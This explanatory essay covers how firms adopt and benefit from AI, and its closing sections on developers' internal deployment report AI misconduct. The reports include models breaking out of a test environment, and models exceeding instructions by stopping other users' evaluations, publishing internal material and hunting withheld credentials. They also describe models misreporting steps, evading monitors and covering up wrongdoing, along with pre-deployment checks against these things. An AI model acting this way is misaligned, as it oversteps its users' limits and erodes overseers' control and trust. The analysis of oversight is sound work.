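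Most of the research (95 of the 134 samples) also observes each firm only once. Vincent and colleagues found that this cross-sectional design tends to inflate correlations overall, but for organisational factors, studies that followed firms over time found stronger effects. The bigger problem for these factors is telling cause from effect. A shoe company that installs computer-controlled cutting machines will need technicians to run them, so a survey taken a year later would find specialists at the companies with new machines even if the machines came first. To show that specialists predict adoption, a researcher would have to count them before the decision and check the forecast on firms outside the original sample.

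### Absorptive capacity

There is still a good theoretical reason to expect specialists to matter. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal proposed that organisations differ in absorptive capacity. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a framework for diagnosing problems with AI in companies, defines this as the ability to recognise, assimilate and apply new knowledge from outside. This ability depends on what the organisation already knows.

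At the insurer, recognition might begin when an employee watches a demonstration of Heron and notices that all the sample claims are short and typed, while many of the insurer's own are handwritten. Assimilation means connecting what the developer reports to the insurer's own work, for example by running Heron on last year's claims and comparing its estimates with what the company paid. To apply the knowledge, the insurer must decide which claims Heron may handle and who checks them. A company where nobody understands such systems may fail at recognition and never find out, because employees need some knowledge to see that the demonstration left out the difficult cases.

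If this explanation is right, specialists should matter more for radical technologies than for incremental ones, because there is more to learn. Dewar and Dutton found that specialists were important for both, which does not establish that difference. Related knowledge can also mislead people. Kasper's engineers knew a great deal about similar machines, yet they dismissed Canon's new one as a copy. An organisation may need specialists in the new technology more than additional experts in the old one.

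*The Deployment Wall* applies this idea to AI but takes it too far. It argues that because frontier models are now widely available, differences in what organisations achieve with them must come from differences in absorptive capacity. But two insurers with equal capacity can get different results because one handles thousands of similar car claims and the other insures a few oil rigs, or because they face different regulators. The argument is also circular if a company's success is the only evidence of its absorptive capacity. A useful measure would have to use information from before the company bought the AI, such as the number of employees who had tested a predictive model on company data.

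### Separate units for new work

Hiring specialists may not be enough if the existing organisation leaves them no room to work. The management scholars Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman recommend that established companies put exploratory work in a separate unit with its own people, processes and culture, while senior managers keep it connected to the rest of the company. They call a company that can run both its existing business and exploratory work ambidextrous. The separation protects new work from targets that suit the existing business. For example, a claims department that judges everyone by files closed per day will be reluctant to let ten good handlers spend three months testing software.

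The food-processing study gives this idea some support. Radical adoption was associated with centralised decisions and incremental adoption with decentralised ones, so a firm that wants both would struggle to find one structure that suits them. Ettlie and colleagues suggested that such a firm could partition itself, or delay or briefly modify the structural changes that come with growth. In product development, too, different structures seem to suit radical and incremental work. Most firms organise both kinds of project in much the same way, but firms have tended to do better at breakthrough products when they use cross-functional teams for radical projects, and at derivative products when they use ordinary functional departments for incremental ones.

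None of this shows that creating a separate unit makes a firm more likely to adopt a radical technology. Ettlie and colleagues inferred the benefit of partitioning from differences between types of adoption, not from comparing firms before and after they created such a unit. Firms that set up special teams may also have better managers or more money. Following firms for longer helps to show what came first, but such studies usually have small samples. *Organizing for radical innovation*, for instance, reports on a three-year study of how 12 large, established firms organised such work. A study of 12 large firms can show in detail how a unit gains or loses support, but not what would have happened without the unit or whether a small firm could afford one.

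Separation also suits the invention of new products better than the adoption of new tools, because a separate unit can often make and sell its own product. The insurer's AI team cannot settle the company's claims alone, so it has to pass on whatever it learns to 400 handlers who were not there. The team may also overlook informal exchanges between handlers and the fraud team that Heron would disrupt. A small central team is probably most useful for work that few people in the company can do, such as testing the model on old claims, if some of its members are experienced handlers who will return to their department. A company with only three technical specialists has a harder choice, because moving them into a new unit would take them away from the systems it already depends on.

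### The same factors in generative AI

Early evidence on generative AI broadly agrees with the older research about size and technical capability. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's centrally managed workplace product, to the financial accounts of US public companies. They compared 417 companies that used the product with 11,784 with no matching record. The adopters were larger and more valuable, and spent more intensively on research and development and on selling, general and administrative costs. Chatterji and colleagues interpret this spending as a sign of earlier investment in intangible assets and organisational capabilities.

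Research spending is a rough but reasonable stand-in for technical specialists. Administrative spending is harder to interpret because it can include advertising and executive pay as well as better management. The finding about size should also be read with care because it concerns only one product. Companies in the comparison group may use a competitor's AI or have staff with personal accounts, which Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge could make the measured differences too small. They excluded public companies matched only to other OpenAI products, such as ChatGPT Business. This keeps known customers out of the comparison group, but if smaller companies tend to choose those products, the exclusion makes adopters look larger than they are. All five authors worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, which gave them access to unusually detailed records that outsiders cannot easily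 check.

In Europe, digital working conditions seem to matter more than national wealth or education. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) concludes that early adoption depends on a digitally integrated workforce and institutional support that sustains absorptive capacity, not on national productivity or the overall stock of human capital. Across 303 combinations of industry and country, the share of workers who reported using generative AI correlated at 0.86 with the share of firms that reported using AI. This is far higher than the correlations in the older studies, but it compares averages for whole industries, which smooth out most of the differences between individual firms. It also doesn't show whether firms or workers moved first. Firms may have bought tools that workers then used, workers may have started using AI on their own and prompted firms to adopt it formally, or the same digital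 infrastructure may have encouraged both.

Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, examines cause and effect more directly. He proposes that adopting one technology builds skills and systems that make the next one easier to adopt, and he tests this with remote work during the pandemic and generative AI afterwards. Well-run firms might be quick to adopt both, so a simple comparison would not show that one led to the other. Schubert therefore used differences in how strongly competition for staff pushed firms towards remote work. A firm that recruits in the same labour markets as employers offering remote jobs has to offer them too. He then estimated how much the additional remote hiring caused by this pressure affected the firm's later use of AI, measured by the share of its job advertisements that mentioned generative AI.

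He found that a 10-percentage-point rise in remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 increased that share by 0.4 percentage points in 2023 and 2024, or four more advertisements in every thousand. When he compared occupations within the same firm, the increase was 0.7 points. An alternative test using commuting times before the pandemic supported the result. Remote work also led firms to hire more people with technical and managerial skills, and firms with those skills adopted more generative AI than other firms with the same opportunity to use it. This is better evidence for absorptive capacity than a one-time survey, because the remote hiring came before the AI adoption.

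The method works only if competition for staff affected AI adoption solely through remote work. That could be wrong if the employers that offered remote jobs were also early users of AI and their competitors copied both. Schubert controls for industry and for firms' technical capabilities before the pandemic, which reduces but does not remove this concern. Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of adoption. They don't capture use by employees who turn to a chatbot without being asked to, and a firm that hires more engineers will probably mention AI more often even if the rest of its staff never use it.

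One of Schubert's results suggests that capability is only part of the explanation. The effect of remote work was considerably larger among firms that later ordered their staff back to the office. He takes such an order as a sign that remote work had gone badly, and suggests that these firms automated to make up for the lost productivity. If he is right, some of the most eager adopters had struggled with the previous technology.

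## From the decision to adopt to effective use

Firms that adopt a technology eagerly do not necessarily use it well. Klein and Knight report observers' estimates that nearly half or more of attempts to implement major technological and administrative changes fail. These estimates are rough because they depend on what each observer counts as failure. Familiar obstacles include new systems that break down or are awkward to use. In one review of computerised technology, 61 per cent of the qualitative studies described how poor quality or availability affected employees' satisfaction and use.

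Other obstacles come from the way organisations make decisions. Senior managers usually choose the technology, while the staff who have to use it may be satisfied with their present methods. Interviews in 91 organisations suggested that managers most often rely on persuasion or orders, which give staff little or no say. A new technology can also take away a role that people value. In a study of a programme that aimed to give diabetes patients more control over their care, doctors and nurses thought the approach was good for patients but struggled to stop acting as the experts. The insurer's handlers may have similar difficulty if Heron estimates each loss and they only check the figure.

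### Climate and fit with users' values

Klein and Sorra's 1996 model explains effective use by two conditions, implementation climate and innovation-values fit. *The meaning and measurement of implementation climate* defines both by users' perceptions. Implementation climate is the extent to which users think their organisation expects, supports and rewards use of the innovation. Innovation-values fit is the extent to which they think using it is consistent with their values. Climate is specific to one innovation, so a friendly, well-run insurer can still have a weak climate for Heron.

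Different policies can produce the same climate. The insurer could run a long training course, seat an expert among the handlers or lower their daily targets for a few months. According to Klein and Knight, no single policy seems essential, but the overall quality of an organisation's policies predicts how well it implements an innovation. In a study of 39 manufacturing plants, those with more money available tended to have better policies.

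Klein and Sorra's range of outcomes includes resistance, avoidance, compliance and commitment. The table applies their model to the insurer.

| Climate | Fit | Expected use | What happens at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Good | Commitment | Handlers have training and time to learn, and think Heron makes decisions fairer. They use it skilfully and report its errors. |
| Strong | Poor | Compliance at best, otherwise resistance | Managers track every use, but handlers think a machine should not judge losses. They open Heron because they have to. |
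| Weak | Good | Occasional | Handlers like Heron but have no training and the same targets as before. A few enthusiasts use it when they have time. |
| Weak | Poor | Avoidance | Handlers ignore Heron, and the insurer pays for licences that nobody uses. |

Compliance is the easiest of these outcomes to mistake for success, because usage logs look the same whether handlers check each figure or approve every estimate without reading it. More rewards would probably produce more compliance, because the handlers object to what Heron does. The insurer might do better to have Heron summarise files and leave the estimates to the handlers. Training and lower targets should help handlers who already like Heron but lack time.

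Klein and Sorra also proposed that the two conditions interact, so that a strong climate helps more where the fit is better. Jacobs, Weiner and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The missing link* with 481 physicians in a community cancer programme of the US National Cancer Institute. Climate and fit were each significantly associated with effective implementation, but their interaction explained only 2.6 per cent of the variation and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). So the evidence that both conditions matter is stronger than the evidence that they interact. If their effects simply add together, training will help sceptical handlers as much as enthusiastic ones, but if they interact, the insurer should deal with the scepticism first.

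Other tests support the model. Holahan, Aronson and colleagues, in *Implementing computer technology*, found strong support for it in 69 schools that were introducing computers into science teaching. Sawang and Unsworth, in *Innovation implementation effectiveness*, studied 135 organisations and found that policies affected use through the climate they created. But neither team assigned climates at random, so finding a system useful could lead people to feel that their employer supports it, rather than the reverse.

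The model predicts use, not benefit. *The meaning and measurement of implementation climate* distinguishes how well people use an innovation from how much the organisation benefits, and both from whether the innovation suited the problem. The insurer's handlers could be fully committed to using Heron and still settle claims no faster, if the delay comes from repair garages taking three weeks to send their invoices.

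### The productivity J-curve

Even a useful technology tends to lower performance at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes this fall partly to how productivity is measured. The paper studies general-purpose technologies, such as computers, which have uses throughout the economy. To benefit from one, firms also have to develop new processes, products, business models and skills. These are valuable assets, but national accounts measure investment in them poorly. When employees spend a month redesigning how they work, statisticians count their hours as an input but largely miss the new procedures as an output, so productivity appears to fall. Later, the firm uses these uncounted assets to produce more, and productivity growth looks faster than it is. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, forming a J on a graph.

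Suppose the insurer normally settles 100,000 claims a year. In year one, handlers spend so much time on training, testing Heron and rewriting procedures that they settle only 90,000. From year two, the same number of handlers settle 105,000. At the end of year two, the insurer has still settled 5,000 fewer claims in total than it would have without Heron, and it makes up the shortfall only at the end of year three. A manager who looked only at annual figures would see a failure in year one and a success in year two, before the shortfall had been made up. If the later gain were 2 per cent a year instead of 5, making up the shortfall would take until the end of year six.

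The example also shows how measurement affects the curve. If accountants valued the new procedures at the 10,000 claims the insurer gave up to create them, measured productivity would not have fallen in year one, though the lost claims would still have affected customers. The accountants would then have to treat the procedures as capital that helps produce the additional 5,000 claims in each later year, so the improvement in productivity would look smaller.

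Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, for uncounted investment related to computer hardware and software. Their figure was 11.3 per cent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. In 2018 they judged the corresponding effects of AI to be small but growing. These estimates cover a whole economy over decades, and they do not imply that every firm in a dip will recover. Klein and Sorra's conditions help explain why a firm might not. If the insurer's managers respond to the bad first year by restoring the old targets, handlers will stop learning, and the insurer will have gone through the dip without getting the later gain.

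### Use and earnings in business surveys

Surveys of AI use mostly measure adoption. The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. It used to ask about use "in producing goods or services", which a manager might not have taken to include drafting emails. Poleg notes that the bureau broadened the question on 17 November 2025 to cover use in "any business function".

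The new question raised the figures so much that the old and new series cannot form a single trend. Under the old question, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that AI use had slipped to 11 per cent, weighting firms by number of employees. With the same weighting, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share at 32 per cent under the new question for November 2025 to January 2026. Actual use could hardly have tripled in a few months. When every firm counts equally, the new figure for the same period is 18 per cent.

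Each series is informative on its own. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that, under the old question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. Under the new question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share of between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, cited by TechInformed, puts the share at just over 21 per cent for the second quarter. In late 2025, slightly over 20 per cent of firms had expected to be using AI by then, so their forecasts were accurate. Firms had been too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share of users to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14 per cent.

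A business can count as an AI user if it has rebuilt its operations around AI or if one employee used a chatbot once in the past fortnight. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 former participants in the bank's small-business programme. Of these, 86 per cent used AI, but only 18 per cent of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations, and about 74 per cent of users had no formal policy on how employees may use it. Owners who once joined a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, so integration may be even rarer among small firms in general.

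Small firms often seem to have willing users but a weak implementation climate. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a survey in which 19 per cent of small-business workers thought that employees exploring tools on their own had driven most of the adoption at their firm, while 11 per cent credited guidance from the organisation. Only about one in ten said they had been offered formal AI training. Under Klein and Sorra's model, these conditions should lead to occasional use by enthusiasts.

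Larger organisations have expanded their use of AI agents, but reported earnings gains from AI have not become much more common. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Only 37 per cent of all respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as the year before. The 40 and 37 per cent figures are not comparable because they describe different groups. The steady earnings figure is more informative, because about nine in ten respondents' organisations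 used AI in both years and the users had another year to learn.

Tinkoff and colleagues also examined a group of high performers, the 6 per cent of respondents who attributed at least 5 per cent of earnings to AI and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. There were 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so roughly 16 per cent of the organisations that redesigned workflows were high performers, against about 2 per cent of those that did not. Redesign is therefore associated with success, although most organisations that tried it were not high performers. It is also unclear which led to the other, since a firm that profits from an early AI project can afford to redesign more of its work. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the question because it advises companies on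 such changes.

A larger survey found even less effect. *Firm Data on AI*, as described in an article in the Japanese technology publication @IT (*AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026), surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, so at most about one in six of the firms using AI reported an effect. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent on average over the next three years, but 60 per cent expected no effect at their own firm.

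### From lines of code to finished software

Surveys depend on what executives notice and choose to credit to AI. Software development leaves a more detailed record because developers log each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code. It compares developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from one year earlier, so that hidden AI use in the comparison group would not distort the result.

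The table gives their estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project. A release is a packaged version for users.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
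| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

A third kind of tool, the autonomous agent, works on its own and submits finished changes for review. Demirer and colleagues added the effects of all three kinds and found a total increase of about 180 per cent in commits and 50 per cent in projects. The total for releases was 30 per cent, but this covers only the two kinds of tool in the table because autonomous agents cannot release software themselves. Agents tend to write longer code, so lines of code overstate the gain, but that does not explain why the effect on releases is so much smaller than the effect on commits.

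Developers may also adopt a tool just as a busy period starts, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23 per cent more commits in the long run. Even if busy periods caused that whole increase, they would explain only a small part of the 109 per cent increase found for AI agents.

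Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage. In their model, suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while people put the same effort into the next. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The 0.75 reflects how much a stage relies on material from the stage before, and the 0.25 inside the brackets reflects how much it relies on human effort. The power of −3 comes from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more code is a poor replacement for more review. If AI doubles the amount of code, the next stage produces 43 per cent more and the one after that 25 per cent more. Even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59 per cent. Demirer and colleagues regard these values as suggestive, partly because the calculation holds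 human effort fixed, whereas a team that saved time on writing code could spend more time on review.

Their data also allow a limited test of the J-curve. If developers needed time to learn, the benefit should grow with time since adoption. Among people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect fell and levelled off for months, then rose sharply after its developer, Anthropic, released a better model. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the period, showed no such rise. The increase therefore seems to come more from better models than from individual learning. However, thirty weeks is a short time for a company to reorganise itself, and the data cover public projects, not the internal software of firms such as the insurer.

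The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, estimated from the number of ratings, stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether people have no more attention to give.

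Estimates of AI's effect on coding still vary widely. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study of 160,000 developers which estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States and had raised quarterly output by 3.6 per cent. The output figure is the effect at the level of AI use the researchers observed, while Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect on people who adopt a tool, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

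### Why use has outpaced results

One explanation for the weak results is that AI has only modest value to most firms so far. *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?* (Fisher, 2025) cites a finding that AI saved workers an average of 2.8 per cent of their time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. Experiments on particular tasks have found much larger effects. In three field experiments summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 2*, developers with AI assistance completed about 26 per cent more tasks. The results are compatible if AI helps with only a small part of the working week. Completing 26 per cent more tasks in the same time means spending about a fifth less time on each, so if AI helps with a seventh of the week, it saves about 3 per cent of the week. But the 2.8 per cent comes from tools of 2025 or earlier, and the Claude Code results suggest that the benefit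 can rise quickly when models improve.

On the J-curve explanation, the same weak results arise because firms are still preparing for later gains. This is plausible for the large firms that have only recently begun to scale agents, since each new kind of use may start another dip. It is less convincing for firms that have used chatbots for several years, because the share reporting higher earnings did not change between McKinsey's two surveys. The explanation is also hard to refute unless its supporters say how long the dip should last. In the insurer's case, a later gain of 2 per cent a year would break even three years after a gain of 5 per cent, so testing the explanation could take a long time.

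Poor implementation would explain why a few firms do well with tools that are available to all. Demirer takes a similar view of software. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, he told Eastwood that the results reflect workflows from before AI, and he recommends smaller teams and more staff for the late stages of development. In software, poor implementation is a more persuasive explanation than weak tools, because the tools clearly increase the amount of code and the gains shrink where people have to review and release it. But the evidence from app stores suggests a limit to what better implementation can achieve, since a company that removed every internal bottleneck would still need customers who want more software. For most other industries, the surveys can't separate the three explanations, because they cover different firms at one point in time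 and rarely record what the firms spent on training and redesign.

Researchers could separate these three explanations by following the same firms from the date of adoption. If the J-curve explanation is right, firms that invest heavily in redesign should do worst at first and improve with time. If implementation is the problem, measures of climate and fit taken before the results are known should predict which firms gain from the same tool. If the tool's value is modest, gains should stay small even at firms with skilled and committed users.

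The insurer could run a version of this study. Suppose its 400 handlers work in 20 teams. It chooses ten teams at random to start using Heron now, and the other ten start a year later. Within each group, five teams get training and lower targets for three months, and five get only the software. The insurer records each team's settled claims, claims it later has to reopen, and hours spent on learning. All teams using Heron receive new versions on the same day, so if the earlier group stays ahead after the later group has started, that would suggest the advantage comes from learning rather than a better model. If the trained teams do better than those given only the software, implementation was holding the untrained teams back. With only 20 teams, the insurer would probably miss a gain of 2 or 3 per cent, so it would have to pool its results with those of other insurers to detect one that small.

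## The developer as the first user of its own model

By the time the insurer begins its trial, the company that built Heron has already used it for months. This is called internal deployment: the developer's own staff and systems use the model for practical work, which makes the developer an adopter as well as a seller. Unlike the insurer, the developer can change the model whenever it likes, and it may use the model to help build the next one.

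Stix and colleagues define internal deployment slightly differently, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Read strictly, this definition excludes a model that the company also sells, even if staff use it with far wider permissions than customers get. It could also include a model that researchers are only testing. Testing is worth separating from practical work because a model that escapes from a test environment exposes weak containment, whereas one that exceeds its instructions during an engineer's project exposes weak permissions or supervision.

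### Configuration, access and stakes

Kwon and Casper compare internal and external deployment by how the developer configures the system, what access its users have and what they use it for. The table summarises their comparison.

| | External deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Trained refusals, content filters and limits on use | Fewer restrictions, sometimes no trained refusals, and more tools |
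| Access | Metered and logged requests through a fixed interface | Staff may rewrite the system's standing instructions, change its tools and let it call other AI systems |
| Stakes | Customer services, with little access to the developer's own data or infrastructure | Private code, detailed user data, and the design and training of later models |

An employee who can rewrite a system's standing instructions can make it cause harm, either deliberately or through a badly worded prompt. An internal system may also have no fixed version. A developer usually updates a commercial service in distinct steps because customers' software has to keep working, but it can continually retrain an internal model and connect it to other systems. Earlier tests are then weaker evidence of how the internal system behaves now.

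The stakes for the developer differ most from those for a customer when the work is AI research. If Heron deletes a file at the insurer, only the insurer is affected, but if the developer's own copy introduces a fault into the program that scores experiments, researchers may unknowingly choose a worse training method, and that would affect later models.

### How much of the work AI does

Developers publish several self-reported figures on how much of their work AI now does, and these measure different things. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of its code. The figure refers to merged code, which engineers have accepted into the company's systems. Kwon and Casper cite an earlier statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that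 AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. The two figures probably cover different code, so the lower later figure is unlikely to mean that Claude's share fell, and neither is a good basis for a trend.

The share of code written by a model is also a poor measure of who did the thinking. An engineer who describes a change, rejects two versions and accepts the third has done much of the work without typing any code. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure responsibility instead. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so any bias in how Claude judges such work would also bias the index.

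Kwon and Casper record that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set internal goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It used "intern" to mean a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. According to another OpenAI figure, mentioned by Transformer, the proportion of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold over six months. This is hard to interpret without the starting proportion, since a rise from 0.01 to 1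 per cent would be a hundredfold.

### The argument for governing internal use

Stix and colleagues argue that internal deployment needs its own governance because companies use their best systems internally first, with fewer safeguards, on work that shapes later systems, and out of public view. They worry about loss of control, in which a system that covertly pursues its own goals helps to build its successors. They also worry that a company could gain great power because its internal systems are far ahead of anything available outside. Their 2025 paper is mostly about future systems, so the events of 2026 partly test it.

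**Developers use their best systems internally before releasing them.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, records that staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic published the card six weeks later and gave only selected partners access to the model. Stix and colleagues expect such gaps to widen. A company that can automate the work of its own AI researchers gains a lead over its competitors, and it may prefer to keep the system to itself, possibly for as long as the system is in service. So far, the documented gaps have lasted weeks or months. A company that needs revenue to pay for its next model also has a strong reason to sell the current one.

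Another objection is that companies normally try out their products in-house. Transformer imagines General Motors letting employees drive souped-up trucks in an enclosed arena, where they can hurt only themselves. But an AI agent with a network connection may affect people outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, prefers the comparison of a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board. Some group has to use a model first, and employees are a sensible choice, but this means that new dangers are likely to appear inside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

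**Internal systems have fewer safeguards.** Stix and colleagues conceded in a footnote that there was no public evidence either way on how lightly companies guard their internal systems. OpenAI provided some in July 2026, when it disclosed that models without their usual guardrails had broken out of a test environment and into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that nobody was appropriately monitoring new models during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation published in DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company takes security reports seriously.

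Both pieces of evidence concern testing, not practical work. Testers often remove refusals because they cannot tell whether a model could do a dangerous task if it declines. The premise also treats all safeguards alike, though it holds better for refusals than for monitoring. Refusals and filters matter less when the users are known employees, but a company can apply monitoring and restricted permissions as strictly inside as outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Refusals still have some value inside, because an employee could turn malicious or an intruder could gain access to an unrestricted model.

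Developers' own figures support the claim that their internal AI systems shape the systems that follow. OpenAI disputes only an extreme version of this claim, that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI) is already happening. In RSI, AI models build better AI models, which then build better ones in turn. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's statement that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". In April, Anthropic also judged that Mythos Preview's unusually large improvement over earlier models came from factors other than AI-accelerated research, though it was less confident of this than for any previous model.

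Neither statement refutes the premise, because a model can influence its successors without working alone. A model that writes the code for an experiment can affect the result even if a person chose the question. Transformer describes a hypothetical scenario in which a model fudges numbers, buries inconvenient results or steers researchers towards dead ends. The model would need only the kind of access that coding agents already have.

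The effect of internal models on the speed of research is harder to establish. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases. Research laboratories also have late stages, such as choosing experiments and waiting for training runs, which could limit the gains from faster coding. The best outside estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that is right, AI is already speeding up research substantially, even though people still direct the work.

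Outsiders cannot see how a developer uses a model internally. A released model produces evidence its developer does not control, including user complaints, journalists' investigations and researchers' tests. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model produces none of this, and that current laws leave gaps in what companies must disclose. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from the developers, who could have kept some of those incidents secret.

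This premise was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to have METR assess its models and safety practices, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, the organisation behind Stix and colleagues' paper, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the arrangement's limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In thezvi's view, this falls short of the employee-level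 access that Altman promised in September. Still, a few outsiders can now see some internal use instead of relying only on the company's account.

Even if all four premises are true, a reliable model could work on its successors, unseen and with few restrictions, and do no harm. The argument is that nobody should assume a model is reliable before checking, and that the public cannot currently tell whether the company has checked. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend that companies test a system for covert pursuit of its own goals before staff use it, set tiers of internal access, and create two internal oversight bodies. Developers have since introduced some such checks.

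### Twenty-four hours before staff use

Anthropic used to give its staff a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that the company added a 24-hour testing period before wider internal use. During that time, it kept the first usable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code and gave access only to a small testing group, to reduce the chance that a misaligned model would damage the company's systems from within.

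Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. An automated auditor put the model through many simulated situations. The team then repeated the audit while suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test, in case the model behaved well only when it detected one. They also checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and measured how well it could evade safeguards and how much reasoning it could do without writing it down. In addition, the team replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents, reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training, and had security specialists try to persuade it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

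The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to help with theft even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction it had received. The team also found warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side-task without alerting a monitor, and it could do more reasoning without leaving a written trace. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs for hard mathematical problems. The team recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model after research leaders reviewed the recommendation.

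The most worrying behaviour appeared afterwards, during internal use, when Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped every user's similar evaluations despite explicit warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Early versions also searched for login credentials that staff had intentionally withheld. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal. The company changed the training several times in response and reports that the final version is much better, though not free of such tendencies.

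Anthropic calls the review a "coarse go/no-go check" and explains why it missed these problems. The automated auditor has trouble simulating the very long sessions in which they occurred. The worst behaviour is rare, so testers need many sessions to see it. A small testing group can't reproduce the variety of a whole company's work, and the short deadline led testers to focus on the most blatant failures. Anthropic also concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier version of the model to find technical faults in them.

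Some behaviours are so rare that most one-day reviews would miss them. In its monitoring, Anthropic found clear cases of the model covering up its own wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. At that rate, a team that read 100,000 ordinary transcripts would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding a case. Targeted tests can provoke a behaviour much more often than ordinary work does, but only if the testers already know which behaviour to test for.

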